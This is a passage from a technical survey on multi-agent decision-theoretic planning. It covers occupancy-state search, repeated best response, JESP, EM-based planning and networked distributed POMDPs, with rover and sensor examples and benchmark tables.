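With three agents, the joint reward can contain products of three variables, and the best-response function may no longer be convex. Suppose the team earns a reward only if three rovers all visit a site, and rover 2 goes with probability t and rover 3 with probability 1 − t. At t = 0 and t = 1, one of these two rovers never goes, so the probability that both go is 0. At t = 0.5, it is 0.25. A straight line between the two ends would put it at 0 there too, so it would underestimate what rover 1 can gain by going, and the upper bound would not hold.

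Petrik and Zilberstein suggest treating agents 2 and 3 as one agent, with a coordinate for every product of their variables. This restores convexity, but if each agent has five dimensions, the pair has 25. Another option is to keep the product of three variables and solve a bilinear program for each best response, but they doubt this would work for more than a few agents. The mixed-integer formulation has a similar problem, because its conditions are linear only when the objective multiplies no more than two agents' variables.

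The method works without such changes for larger teams if every joint reward involves only two agents and the team can be split into two groups whose members share no rewards with each other. Then x can hold the occupancy measures of one group and y those of the other. For example, four rovers in a row, each sharing a site only with its neighbours, can be split into rovers 1 and 3 and rovers 2 and 4, but three rovers that each share a site with both of the others cannot be split. The automatic reduction of dimensions is also hard to extend to teams that cannot be split this way, because it relies on a matrix decomposition that takes polynomial time, and the corresponding decompositions for three or more agents are often intractable.

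## Searching over distributions of local states

The coverage set algorithm and the bilinear method search through complete policies and work best with two agents. In 2012, Dibangoye and colleagues introduced a planner that instead builds the joint policy step by step, choosing what every agent will do at one time step before moving on to the next. It found optimal policies for teams of up to ten agents whose joint reward depended on all of them.

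A planner that works forward in time calculates the probability of every joint state at the next step from the rules it has chosen so far. It uses this distribution because the agents have not yet acted, so the actual state is unknown. The distribution is all the planner has to store about the earlier steps.

### The distribution as a planning state

A *decision rule* σᵢ gives agent i's action in each of its local states at one time step. A joint decision rule σ contains one such rule for each agent. Let ηₜ(s) be the probability that the team is in joint state s at step t, given the rules for all earlier steps. If the team now follows σ, the next distribution is

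ηₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ P(s′ | s, σ(s)) · ηₜ(s)

and the expected reward for the step is

ρ(ηₜ, σ) = Σₛ ηₜ(s) · R(s, σ(s))

Both formulas need only the current distribution and the new rule, so planning for the team becomes an MDP of its own. Its states are distributions and its actions are joint decision rules. It is deterministic, because the distribution already covers all the random outcomes, and it is fully observed, because the planner can always calculate where it is. Writing χ(η, σ) for the next distribution, the best achievable value from step t onwards is

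Vₜ(η) = max over σ of [ρ(η, σ) + Vₜ₊₁(χ(η, σ))], with V = 0 at the end of the mission

Dibangoye and colleagues call this distribution an *occupancy state*. It averages over everything the agents might observe, unlike the belief that an agent maintains in a POMDP, which changes with each observation. Only the planner uses the occupancy state. During the mission, each agent uses its local state and the time to look up its action in a table. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) traces this way of planning to Hans Witsenhausen, who introduced it in 1973 and whose version later became known as the designer's approach.

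When transitions are independent and the start state is known, the distribution splits into one factor per agent. Suppose that ηₜ(s) is a product of local distributions ηₜⁱ(sᵢ), as it is at the start. Each transition probability is also a product, so

ηₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ ∏ᵢ Pᵢ(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, σᵢ(sᵢ)) · ηₜⁱ(sᵢ) = ∏ᵢ [Σ Pᵢ(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, σᵢ(sᵢ)) · ηₜⁱ(sᵢ)], with the last sum over agent i's local states

The second step works because each factor contains only one agent's local state. For ten agents with 100 local states each, the planner can therefore update 1,000 numbers instead of 10²⁰.

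In the two-rover example, both rovers begin in *start* and can only drive. Each local distribution moves from *start* to *fast* and *slow* with probability 0.5 each, so each of the four joint states has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The planner then has to choose among sixteen joint decision rules for the second step. The table gives the team's reward for two of them, and for the best joint action if both rovers could see the whole state:

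| Joint state | Probability | Both "always shared" | Both "shared only if fast" | Best joint action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast, fast | 0.25 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| fast, slow | 0.25 | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| slow, fast | 0.25 | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| slow, slow | 0.25 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| **Expected reward** | | **12** | **11** | **12.5** |

### Markov policy search

The 2012 algorithm, Markov policy search, explores a tree. The root is the initial distribution, each branch is a joint decision rule, and each later node is the distribution that results from applying that rule. The algorithm adapts learning real-time A*, which runs repeatedly from the start of a problem to its end and improves its estimates for the nodes it visits.

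Every node the planner visits has an upper and a lower bound on its value. To get the first upper bound, the planner assumes that every agent can see the full state, solves one ordinary MDP for the whole team, and averages the MDP's values over η. The real team cannot exceed this bound because it has less information. For the two rovers the bound is 12.5, which is 0.5 above the true optimum. The difference comes from the case in which both drives are slow. Rovers that could see each other would then both choose their private sites and earn 10 instead of 8.

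For a lower bound, the planner can use the value of any joint policy, such as a random one. It then runs a series of trials:

1. At the current node, find the joint decision rule with the highest upper bound, which is its immediate reward plus the upper bound of the node it leads to.
2. Set the current node's upper bound to this value.
3. Move to the next node and repeat until the mission ends.
4. Evaluate the joint policy made up of the chosen rules. If it is the best so far, raise the lower bounds to match.

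The search ends when the upper and lower bounds at the root are within a chosen tolerance ε of each other. When a rule looks better than it is, the search explores it, which lowers its upper bound until another rule looks more promising. The upper bounds never drop below the true values because each update takes the maximum over all rules. If the user stops early, the error is therefore at most the remaining gap between the bounds, as with the bilinear method.

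Suppose the search for the two rovers starts with "always private" for both, which gives a lower bound of 10. No rewards follow the second step, so the bounds on the rules there are exact, and the best choice is "always shared" for both, with a value of 12. The upper bound falls from 12.5 to 12 and the lower bound rises to 12, so the search ends.

### Choosing a rule without listing them all

The difficult part of a trial is finding the best joint decision rule. In one benchmark, two agents must meet on an 8 × 8 grid. Each agent has 64 local states and five actions, so there are 5¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁸⁹, joint decision rules for every time step. Dibangoye and colleagues tested a version of the algorithm that lists every joint decision rule, and it ran out of memory on every large problem.

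Their main version treats the choice as a constraint optimisation problem. It has one variable for each agent and local state, and the variable's value is the action the agent takes there. Each joint state contributes a *soft constraint*, a function that assigns a score to every combination of actions:

η(s) · [R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_MDP(s′)], with the sum over next states s′

V_MDP is the value of the MDP in which every agent sees the full state. The first upper bound for a rule is the sum of the scores of all the joint states. If the planner has already tried a rule at this node, it may have a tighter upper bound, so it adds a correction that applies only to that rule. A constraint solver then searches for the assignment with the highest total. The 8 × 8 grid needs 128 variables and 4,096 soft constraints, each involving two variables.

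The advantage is that a solver can reject many joint rules at once. The two rovers have four variables: what each does after a fast drive and what each does after a slow one. Suppose the solver has found the assignment worth 12 and now tries sending rover 1 to its private site after a fast drive. Even with the best remaining action in each joint state, the rewards would be 10, 10, 12 and 10, an average of 10.5. Because this is below 12, the solver can discard all eight joint rules that include this choice without evaluating each one.

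This is not guaranteed to be fast. Choosing a joint decision rule for the last step is the team decision problem from the NP-hardness proof, so some cases will take exponential time unless P = NP.

### The 2012 benchmarks

Dibangoye and colleagues compared the algorithm with a bilinear solver and with two exact solvers for general Dec-POMDPs, GMAA\*-ICE and IPG, which search through policies based on histories. In the recycling problem, each robot has two local states and three actions. ISR and Pentagon are navigation problems. All the problems in this table have two agents, and the times are in seconds:

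| Problem | Joint states | Horizon | Markov policy search | Bilinear solver | GMAA\*-ICE | IPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling robots | 4 | 50 | 0.5 | 8,849 | 1.3 | no result |
| Meeting, 3 × 3 grid | 81 | 5 | 0.13 | 571 | 4.4 | 600 |
| Meeting, 8 × 8 grid | 4,096 | 5 | 5.1 | no result | 12.6 | no result |
| ISR | 8,100 | 2 | 2.4 | 3,226 | 0.7 | no result |
| Pentagon | 9,801 | 2 | 1.3 | 4,915 | 1.0 | no result |

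GMAA\*-ICE was faster at the shortest horizons, where there are few histories to consider, but it soon became slower as the horizon grew. On the 8 × 8 grid, it had no result beyond five steps. Markov policy search reached 100 steps in 215 seconds on that grid, and 1,000 steps in 34 seconds on the 3 × 3 grid.

The comparison with the bilinear solver is less direct. Dibangoye and colleagues used a generic version that improves one agent's policy at a time instead of the specialised successive approximation algorithm, though they expected this to make at most a tenfold difference. Their method would still have a large advantage on these problems. But in most states of these benchmarks the agents' rewards depend on each other, and the benchmarks did not include the rover problems with few shared sites that suit the bilinear method.

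To test larger teams, Dibangoye and colleagues combined several recycling robots and assigned random rewards to some combinations of joint state and joint action. With a horizon of ten steps, teams of six took about 5,000 seconds on average. Teams of ten took about 40,000 seconds, or eleven hours, on a more powerful machine. Assigning random rewards to more combinations had little effect on the running time, unlike adding constraints in the coverage set algorithm.

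### Bounds that carry over to other distributions

Markov policy search improves the bounds for each distribution separately, even when two branches lead to almost the same distribution. Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2013) removed this limitation in *Producing Efficient Error-bounded Solutions for Transition Independent Decentralized MDPs* by using the shape of the value function.

If we fix the joint decision rules for all the remaining steps, the team has an expected reward v(s) from each joint state s. Its expected reward from a distribution η over joint states is Σₛ η(s) · v(s), which is linear in η. The optimal value is the maximum of finitely many such linear functions, so it is piecewise linear and convex in the joint distribution η. When written in terms of the separate local distributions, however, the expected reward contains products of different agents' probabilities, as in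 a bilinear program.

The improved algorithm stores its lower bound as a set of vectors v, each with one number per joint state. The vector for a decision rule σ comes from the vector v′ for the step after it:

v(s) = R(s, σ(s)) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, σ(s)) · v′(s′), with the sum over next states s′

Here γ is the discount factor, which is 1 when there is no discounting. Each vector describes a real continuation of the policy, so it gives a valid lower bound at every distribution, including those the planner has never visited.

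For the upper bound, the algorithm stores distributions with the values it has calculated for them. As in the bilinear method, the value function is convex, so the value of any mixture of these distributions is at most the same mixture of their values. Finding the tightest such bound requires solving a linear program for every evaluation. Dibangoye and colleagues use the *sawtooth* bound, which is slightly looser but faster to compute. It mixes one stored distribution with the corners, which are the distributions where a single joint state is certain.

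Suppose that the rovers could take another route, on which each has only a 0.2 chance of a fast drive. The probabilities of the four joint states are then 0.04, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.64. The vector for "always shared", (16, 12, 12, 8), gives a lower bound of 9.6. For the upper bound, the planner can write the new distribution as 0.16 times the old one, whose value is 12, plus 0.12 on each of the two mixed states and 0.6 on "slow, slow". The bound is 0.16 × 12 + 0.12 × 12 + 0.12 × 12 + 0.6 × 10 = 10.8. The planner therefore knows that this route is worth less than the first, with an optimum of 12, and need not search it at all. (Its true value is 10, with both rovers staying private.)

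After each trial, the algorithm removes stored distributions that no longer tighten the upper bound and vectors that the current best policy does not use. It stops when the gap at the root is at most ε, which guarantees a joint policy within ε of the optimum. With ε = 0.1 and horizon 100, the times in seconds were:

| Problem | 2012 algorithm | 2013 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting, 2 × 2 grid | 347 | 81 |
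| Meeting, 8 × 8 grid | 215 | 25 |
| MIT navigation | 1,236 | 242 |
| ISR navigation | 1,294 | 336 |

The new algorithm was between four and nine times faster on these four problems. On the 3 × 3 grid, the 2013 paper reports 2,213 seconds for the old algorithm and 208 for the new one. But the 2012 paper reports 13 seconds for the old algorithm on the same problem and horizon, so the speedup there is unclear.

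### Missions without an end

Some teams have no fixed final step, and γ is then less than 1. One solution is to plan for a finite number of steps T and ignore the rest. If ‖r‖ is the difference between the highest and lowest reward for a single step, the loss from stopping at T is at most γᵀ‖r‖ / (1 − γ). To keep it below ε, the planner needs

T = log((1 − γ)ε / ‖r‖) / log γ, rounded up

For ‖r‖ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 44 steps with γ = 0.9 but 688 with γ = 0.99. The planner needs separate bounds for each step, and the resulting policy has a joint decision rule for each.

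The 2013 paper also introduced *Markov policy graph search*, which finds shorter policies. Each node in the graph has a joint decision rule and a single successor. The team follows the rule for one step and then moves to the successor, whatever the agents have observed. Because the graph is finite, the team eventually revisits a node and then repeats the same cycle. The agents stay synchronised by counting steps, and each agent's action still depends on its local state.

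Every node corresponds to a vector in the lower bound. After a trial, the planner compares the new nodes with the old ones. It discards a new node if an old one has the same rule and the same successor. If a new node is worth at least as much as an old one in every joint state, the old node takes over its rule and successor. The planner also deletes any node that the team cannot reach from the start. It then recalculates the value of each remaining node x, with rule σₓ and successor y, from the linear equations

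vₓ(s) = R(s, σₓ(s)) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, σₓ(s)) · v_y(s′), with the sum over next states s′

The search also uses the discount to set the length of each trial. It ends a trial at step t once the gap there is at most ε / γᵗ, because discounting reduces a gap of that size to ε at the start.

With γ = 0.9, both new algorithms found policies of nearly the same value, but the graphs were smaller:

| Problem | Fixed number of steps: nodes and time | Cyclic graph: nodes and time |
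|---|---|---|
| Recycling robots | 109, under 1 s | 2, under 1 s |
| Meeting, 3 × 3 grid | 88, 2 s | 2, 45 s |
| Meeting, 8 × 8 grid | 67, 4 s | 10, 1 s |
| ISR | 102, 6 s | 66, 39 s |
| Pentagon | 102, 7 s | 18, 2 s |

These are the times to find a good policy. Proving that the policy is within ε of the optimum takes longer, and the version with a fixed number of steps often converged first. In each trial, its sets of vectors grow by at most one vector per step, whereas the graph search adds every new vector to the same set, which slows later updates.

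General solvers mostly did much worse. On the 3 × 3 grid, the only one with a result took 9,714 seconds and reached a value of 4.64, against 5.82 for the cyclic graph. For the recycling robots, policy iteration built a 15,552-node controller with a value of 27.2. But a nonlinear programming method found a one-node controller with the best value, 31.9, in under a second, so a specialised algorithm is not needed for this benchmark.

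### Where the search stops scaling

The largest teams in the 2013 experiments had 14 recycling robots, though one sentence in the paper mentions 15. For these teams, the new algorithms took less than a day on average, while the 2012 algorithm took almost three days.

A recycling robot has two local states, so 14 robots have 16,384 joint states. Four rovers with 50 local states each have 6.25 million, and five have 312 million. The distribution over joint states factors into a short list of probabilities for each rover, but the value vectors do not factor, because the joint reward depends on combinations of local states. Each vector has an entry for every joint state, and the constraint optimisation problem needs a soft constraint for every joint state with positive probability.

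Rewards for events at different times can further increase the number of joint states. The search uses a reward that depends on a single step, so if one rover visits a shared site in the morning and another visits it in the afternoon, their local states must record the visits. Five shared sites can require five extra bits per rover, which would multiply the number of joint states for two rovers by up to 1,024. The bilinear method can reward such pairs of visits without the extra bits.

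The other obstacle is choosing a joint decision rule. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) lets the planner choose one agent's rule at a time, even though the agents will act at the same moment. Maximising over the rules in turn gives the same result as maximising over them together, provided that each choice takes the later ones into account. Once the planner has a vector that estimates the value of the later choices, it can pick the best action for each of the agent's local states separately. The work per choice is then polynomial in the size of the distribution, but that size still grows exponentially with the number of agents, n, and the number of planning steps increases by a factor of n.

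In one-hour runs with a horizon of ten, the sequential method found a policy worth 185.5 for seven recycling robots. The version that chose all the rules together ran out of time with six robots. Independent Q-learning, in which each robot learns separately, reached 91.1 with seven. With two agents on the 3 × 3 grid and a horizon of 100, the sequential method reached 94.35, which matches the upper bound from 2013, and independent Q-learning reached 94.32.

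### The same idea in other problems

Dibangoye and colleagues soon extended the method to Dec-POMDPs without independent transitions. There, the distribution must cover the agents' histories as well as the state, and its size can grow exponentially with time. *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs* shortens the histories by merging those that give an agent the same information, and tries to keep only the most recent actions and observations. One to four recent steps were enough on five benchmarks, and the method solved all five for horizons of at least ten steps, longer than any earlier exact solver. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* notes that the method's running time is still exponential in the worst case.

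Other work uses structure in the problem to reduce the size of the value vectors. *Structural Results for Cooperative Decentralized Control Models* (Dibangoye, Buffet and Simonin) shows that if the reward depends on the state but not on the actions, the vectors need only one number per state, even when the agents' policies need whole histories. *Exploiting Separability in Multiagent Planning with Continuous-State MDPs* (Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues) uses conditions under which the value function splits into parts, which allows larger teams.

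Since 2025, most new uses have been in games between opponents. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) plans over the same kind of distribution when one player commits to a policy and the other responds. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025) turns any two-player zero-sum game with partial observations into one with independent transitions. A player's local state in the new game is the set of all distributions consistent with its own decision rules so far, whatever the opponent has chosen. Each new rule a player chooses changes only its own set, even if the players' actions affect each other in the original game. The actual distribution is the one that both sets contain.

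*An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (2026) applies the idea of choosing one player's decision rule at a time to zero-sum partially observable stochastic games. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), such constructions work for both teams and opponents because they depend on who knows what, not on how the rewards are divided. The number of possible decisions remains the main difficulty. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) explores how to use the decision rules from this kind of planning without listing or sampling the whole space of distributions.

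## Local improvement, inference and sparse reward networks

The exact planners handle two agents or, with heuristic search, about a dozen very small ones. For larger teams, planners usually find a good joint policy that may not be optimal.

### Improving one policy at a time

Repeated best response starts from any joint policy and works through the agents in turn:

1. Fix the policies of all agents except agent i.
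2. Solve agent i's augmented MDP, its own MDP with the expected joint rewards added.
3. If the solution is strictly better than agent i's current policy, adopt it. Otherwise keep the current policy.
4. Go on to the next agent, and stop when all n agents in a row have kept their policies.

To see that the team's value never falls, separate the parts of the global value that depend on agent i's policy from the rest:

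GV = [V(πᵢ) + Σₖ cₖ · P(Eₖⁱ | πᵢ) · ∏ⱼ P(Eₖʲ | πⱼ)] + rest

The sum covers the constraints that include agent i, and the product covers the other agents in each constraint. The bracket is the value of πᵢ in the augmented MDP. The rest contains the other agents' local values and the constraints without agent i, none of which changes in this step. Any increase in the value of πᵢ in the augmented MDP therefore raises the team's value by the same amount.

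The process also stops, because there are finitely many deterministic joint policies and none can occur twice, since every change of policy strictly raises the global value. At the end, each agent's policy is a best response to the others. Without the strict improvement rule, agents could switch between equally good policies forever.

A round for 100 agents takes only 100 MDP solutions, but the result depends on the starting point. The two rovers have three stable pairs of policies, and if rover 1 moves first, rover 2's initial policy decides which one they reach:

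| Rover 2 starts with | Rover 1's response | Rover 2's response | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always private | Always private | Always private | 10 |
| Shared only if fast | Shared only if fast | Shared only if fast | 11 |
| Shared only if slow | Shared only if fast | Shared only if fast | 11 |
| Always shared | Always shared | Always shared | 12 |

The loss can be arbitrarily large. If the joint reward were 1,000 instead of 8, the best pair would be worth 1,004, but "always private" for both would still be stable at 10, since neither rover can earn any of the joint reward by going to the shared site alone.

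The usual remedy is to run the method from several random starting points and keep the best result. If rover 2's first policy is equally likely to be any of the four, a single run finds the optimum with probability 0.25, and at least one of ten runs finds it with probability 0.94.

But random policies become less varied in larger problems. Suppose a drive has 30 equally likely outcomes instead of two, half of them fast, and a random policy picks a site for each outcome by tossing a coin. Nearly all such policies visit the shared site about half the time, so most runs end at 11. About one start in ten visits it with a probability above 0.625, the threshold for reaching the optimum. With 300 outcomes, fewer than one in 100,000 do. The planner can avoid this by drawing rover 2's event probability at random between 0 and 1 and letting rover 1 respond to it. The chance of reaching the optimum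 of 12 is then 0.375, however many outcomes there are.

### JESP

*Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) applied repeated best response to general Dec-POMDPs under the name JESP (Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies). Finding a best response is much harder there because agent i must reason about what its teammates have observed, since their observations determine their actions. Agent i therefore faces a POMDP in which each state combines the system state with the other agents' observation histories, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon.

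Nair and colleagues tested two versions on the decentralised tiger problem. The simpler version tried every policy of the agent whose turn it was, and took 318 seconds with a horizon of three steps. The other built the best response by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step, and finished almost instantly. Its running time still rose from 0.1 seconds at five steps to 1.4 at six and 30 at seven. A transition-independent Dec-MDP avoids this growth because a best response there depends only on the current local state and the time.

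One of their reward functions shows how a poor plan can be stable. Listening gives the team a reward of −2 per step. If both agents open the right-hand door, the team receives 20 when the tiger is on the left and 0 when it is on the right, an average of 10 per step. If one agent opens a door alone, the team receives 9 if the agent chooses correctly and −101 if it opens the tiger's door. Each sound is accurate with probability 0.85, so after listening once, opening a door alone is worth 0.85 × 9 − 0.15 × 101 = −7.5. An agent whose partner always listens therefore does best by listening too. Over two steps, always listening is worth −4, while the optimal plan, in which both agents always open the right-hand door, is worth 20. JESP sometimes stopped at −4, but random restarts found the optimum.

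### Turning reward into probability

Another approach changes all the agents' policies a little at a time. *Scalable Multiagent Planning using Probabilistic Inference* (Kumar, Zilberstein and Toussaint, 2011) translates planning into the standard statistical problem of finding the parameters that make an observation most likely.

The translation adds a constant to the rewards so that none is negative, and scales them to lie between 0 and 1. It then imagines an experiment in which the mission stops at a random time T, and a signal r̂ comes up 1 with probability equal to the scaled reward at that moment. For a mission without an end and with discount factor γ, the probability of stopping at T is (1 − γ)γᵀ. The probability of the signal is then

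P(r̂ = 1) = Σ (1 − γ) · γᵀ · E[scaled reward at time T], over all T ≥ 0

The probability of the signal equals the team's expected discounted reward, up to a constant factor and shift, so the joint policy that makes the signal most likely is the best plan. For a fixed horizon without discounting, every stopping time is equally likely.

The method for maximising this probability is expectation-maximisation (EM), which statisticians use to fit models with hidden variables. Here the hidden variables are the stopping time and everything that happened before it. Each iteration has two steps:

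- The expectation step computes, for every agent, local state s and action a, a weight μ(s, a). This is the probability that the signal comes up and the agent took action a in state s, added up over all times before the stop. The planner works forwards to find how likely each state is and backwards to find how likely the signal is from there.
- The maximisation step sets the new probability of action a in state s to μ(s, a) divided by the sum of the weights of all actions in s.

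Actions that often precede a reward become more likely. The global value never falls from one iteration to the next, so a user can stop the algorithm at any time.

In the two-rover example, the weight of an action is its current probability times the reward that the rover expects to contribute, including joint reward. Suppose both rovers start by tossing a coin between the two sites. With an expected joint reward of 4, the shared site is then worth 8 after a fast drive and 4 after a slow one, compared with 5 for the private site. The new probabilities of choosing the shared site are 8/13 and 4/9. The iterations continue as follows:

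| Iteration | P(shared), fast drive | P(shared), slow drive | Global value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 11.0 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 11.9 |

After a slow drive, the rovers at first become less likely to choose the shared site. But by the fourth iteration, each rover visits the site often enough after fast drives that it becomes the other's better choice even after a slow drive. The values then approach the optimum of 12. Repeated best response from the same starting point ends at 11 because rover 1 immediately rules out the shared site after a slow drive.

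EM can converge to local optima too. If each rover's initial policy chooses the shared site with probability 0.1, both rovers end up at their private sites, with a value of 10. An action whose probability is zero has zero weight in the update, so its probability stays at zero. The initial policy must therefore give every action a positive probability.

Kumar and colleagues argue that EM finds better local optima than repeated best response. EM's solutions satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the standard first-order test for an optimum under constraints, and Kumar and colleagues write that best response does not guarantee this. However, best response does guarantee it in a transition-independent Dec-MDP. Each agent's flow equations limit only its own occupancy measure, and the first-order effect of a joint change is the sum of the effects of each agent's change alone. If every policy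 is a best response, none of those effects is positive, so the conditions hold. The stronger argument for EM is that it avoids JESP's exponential best-response computation when agents see their states imperfectly.

### Messages along reward links

If the team's reward is a sum of terms that each involve a few agents, the expectation step does not have to consider every joint state, which would be infeasible for a large team. Because the transitions are independent, the expected value of a term depends only on the policies of the agents in it. Kumar and colleagues call each such part of the value a *value factor*.

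The algorithm passes messages on a graph with a node for each agent and each factor, and a link wherever an agent belongs to a factor. In each iteration, every factor computes weights for its own agents and sends them to those agents. Each agent adds the weights it receives, rescales the sums to get its new policy, and sends that policy back to its factors. The factors can compute their weights in parallel, and the largest test problem ran about eight times faster on eight cores than on one.

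The tests used networks of 5, 11, 15 and 20 sensors that track moving targets. A target appears on an edge between two neighbouring sensors, and the team receives a reward of 80 if both scan that edge at once. Otherwise, the team receives a penalty of 1 for each scanning sensor. Scanning drains the sensor's battery, which has five levels of charge, and recharging also carries a penalty of 1. Because the sensors sometimes miss a target or report one that is not there, each needs some memory. Kumar and colleagues gave every sensor a *finite-state controller*, a policy that has a fixed number of memory states and updates its current state after each observation.

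The 20-sensor problem has about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ joint states, but an iteration took 5 seconds with two memory states per sensor and 171 seconds with five. The value settled within 200 iterations. With five memory states it reached 4,154, compared with −32 for random controllers.

It is unclear how close these plans are to the optimum. The only upper bound assumes that the sensors detect every target at every step, and EM reached between 36% and 49% of that bound on the four networks. The optimum could lie anywhere between EM's value and the bound.

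For comparison, Kumar and colleagues gave the same problem to Snopt, a commercial solver for nonlinear optimisation. It could solve only the five-sensor network, and only after they reduced the number of battery levels:

| Battery levels | Memory states | EM: value and time | Snopt: value and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 671, 4 s | 79, 5 s |
| 2 | 4 | 710, 36 s | 140, 139 s |
| 3 | 2 | 973, 9 s | 906, 18 s |
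| 3 | 4 | 1,062, 107 s | 1,025, 1,078 s |

Beyond these sizes, Snopt ran out of its 2 GB of memory. With two battery levels, Snopt stopped at poor local optima, but with three levels and four memory states its plan was within 4% of EM's and the main difference was speed. On the 11-sensor network, EM also matched hand-designed controllers built around the targets' movements. EM did much better than these controllers once recharging was penalised, scoring 5.3 against −3.4, because they did not save power. None of these tests compared EM with repeated best response.

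### ND-POMDPs

The sensor problem is an example of a *networked distributed POMDP*, or ND-POMDP, a model from Nair, Varakantham and colleagues (2005), in *Networked Distributed POMDPs*. It keeps independent transitions and observations but differs from a transition-independent Dec-MDP in what the agents can see and in how it describes the reward. The outside features, such as the targets' positions, form an *unaffectable* state sᵤ, separate from the agents' local states sᵢ. Transitions split by agent as before, and the model also requires that

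- O(ω | s, a) = ∏ᵢ Oᵢ(ωᵢ | sᵢ, sᵤ, aᵢ), where s is the state after the action and ωᵢ is agent i's observation
- R(s, a) = Σₗ Rₗ(sₗ, sᵤ, aₗ), where sₗ and aₗ are the local states and actions of the agents in group l

The agents' pooled observations may not reveal the state. An agent may be unsure even of its own local state, so its policy generally has to use its observation history. The unaffectable state may also change at random, so two sensors watching the same target have correlated observations, and the planner has to keep track of the target when it evaluates the sensors' policies together.

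Each group l forms a link in a network, and agents that share a link are neighbours. Dibangoye and colleagues point out that a transition-independent Dec-MDP allows a reward that involves every agent at once. The formula above can express such a reward with a single group containing the whole team, but the network then does not reduce the computation.

The value of a joint policy splits along the same links as the reward. This is true at the last step because only the immediate reward remains. If it is true from step t + 1 onwards, the expected future value of link l depends only on sᵤ and the agents in l. The probabilities of everything that can happen to the other agents then add up to 1 and drop out, so the split also holds at step t. An agent looking for a best response can therefore ignore all agents except its neighbours.

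LID-JESP, the local algorithm in the 2005 paper, uses this property to let the agents plan by exchanging messages before the mission. In each cycle, every agent works out how much it could gain by changing its policy and tells its neighbours. It changes its policy only if its gain is the largest in its neighbourhood, and ties go to the agent with the lower number.

This rule prevents neighbours from changing at the same time. Suppose rover 1 always stays private and rover 2 always goes to the shared site, for a value of 7. Rover 1's best response is to go to the shared site, and rover 2's is to stay private. If both switch at once, they exchange roles, the value is still 7, and they can repeat this forever. Agents that are not neighbours can safely change together because no reward term contains both of them, so their gains add up.

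The agents also have to detect when none of them can improve further, although none sees the whole network. Each agent counts cycles, resetting its count to zero whenever it can still improve and lowering it to match any neighbour's smaller count. The effect of a reset therefore spreads by one link per cycle. The agents stop when their counts reach the network's diameter, the largest number of links on a shortest path between two agents. By then, the effect of any reset would have reached every agent.

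Nair and colleagues also give an exact method, the global optimal algorithm (GOA), for networks without cycles in which every link joins two agents. It picks one agent as the root of the tree. For each policy its parent might have, an agent finds its own best policy, counting the rewards it shares with its parent and the best values its children can achieve in response. With K policies per agent, GOA evaluates 3K² pairs of policies for a chain of four agents instead of K⁴ joint policies, which for K = 1,000 is 3 million instead of a trillion. If the network has cycles, GOA chooses a set of agents whose removal would break them and repeats the calculation for every combination of those agents' policies.

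GOA's main weakness is its dependence on K, since the number of history-based policies grows very rapidly with the horizon. In tests on chains of three and four sensors, GOA was orders of magnitude slower than LID-JESP. LID-JESP was about ten times faster than JESP at the longer horizons tested, which went up to six steps. With five sensors and a horizon of two, LID-JESP computed an average of 21 best responses, compared with 10.6 for JESP, but each required less computation because it involved only neighbours. LID-JESP's results varied with the starting policies, so it still needed restarts to find good plans.

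### Learning when the model is unknown

These planners need the transition probabilities in advance, and measuring them often takes a lot of work. In *Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Networked Distributed POMDPs*, Zhang and Lesser instead let the agents in such a network learn from experience, and use distributed constraint optimisation to coordinate what they learn.

*Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, from October 2026, studies agents that do not coordinate. Each agent sees only its own states, actions and rewards, and tries to maximise its average reward per step over unlimited time. A team is the special case in which all agents have the same reward.

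Each agent maintains an estimated occupancy measure, the share of time it aims to spend on each state-action pair, and derives its policy from it. At every step the agent does the following:

1. It takes an action and divides the reward by its estimated share of time for that state-action pair. Rarely used pairs thus count for more each time they occur, which makes up for their rarity.
2. It records the transition. Whenever its number of visits to a pair reaches a power of two, it narrows the range of transition probabilities that it considers plausible.
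3. It shifts its occupancy measure towards the pair it has just used, by an amount proportional to the result of step 1. It then moves to the nearest occupancy measure that satisfies the flow equations for some plausible transition probabilities and gives every pair at least a small share δ.

The main theorem bounds *regret*, the amount by which an agent's average reward falls short of what the best fixed policy would have earned against the policies the others actually used. With high probability, every agent's regret after T steps is at most of order 1/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound depends on the sizes of the local state spaces, not on the far larger number of joint states.

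The theorem applies once the number of steps T is at least 256 · S³ · A · H⁴ / δ⁴, where S and A are the largest numbers of local states and actions, and H is the longest expected time an agent needs to visit all its states. For S = 4, A = 2, H = 10 and δ = 0.01, that is about 3 × 10¹⁶ steps. This is a worst-case condition, so learning may work much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

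If every agent has low regret, their joint policies over time form an approximate *coarse correlated equilibrium*, meaning that no agent could have gained much by using one fixed policy throughout while the others behaved as they did. Low regret is a poor measure of how well the team performs. If the two rovers stay private on every mission, neither has any regret, although they could have earned 12 instead of 10 by changing together.

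The learning rule converges to a Nash equilibrium under a further condition, called *variational stability*. There must be a single equilibrium such that, from any other joint policy, the agents' rates of gain from moving towards it have a positive sum. A team with several stable joint policies, such as the two rovers, cannot meet this condition. At any stable joint policy other than that equilibrium, no agent gains by moving in any direction, so the sum cannot be positive.

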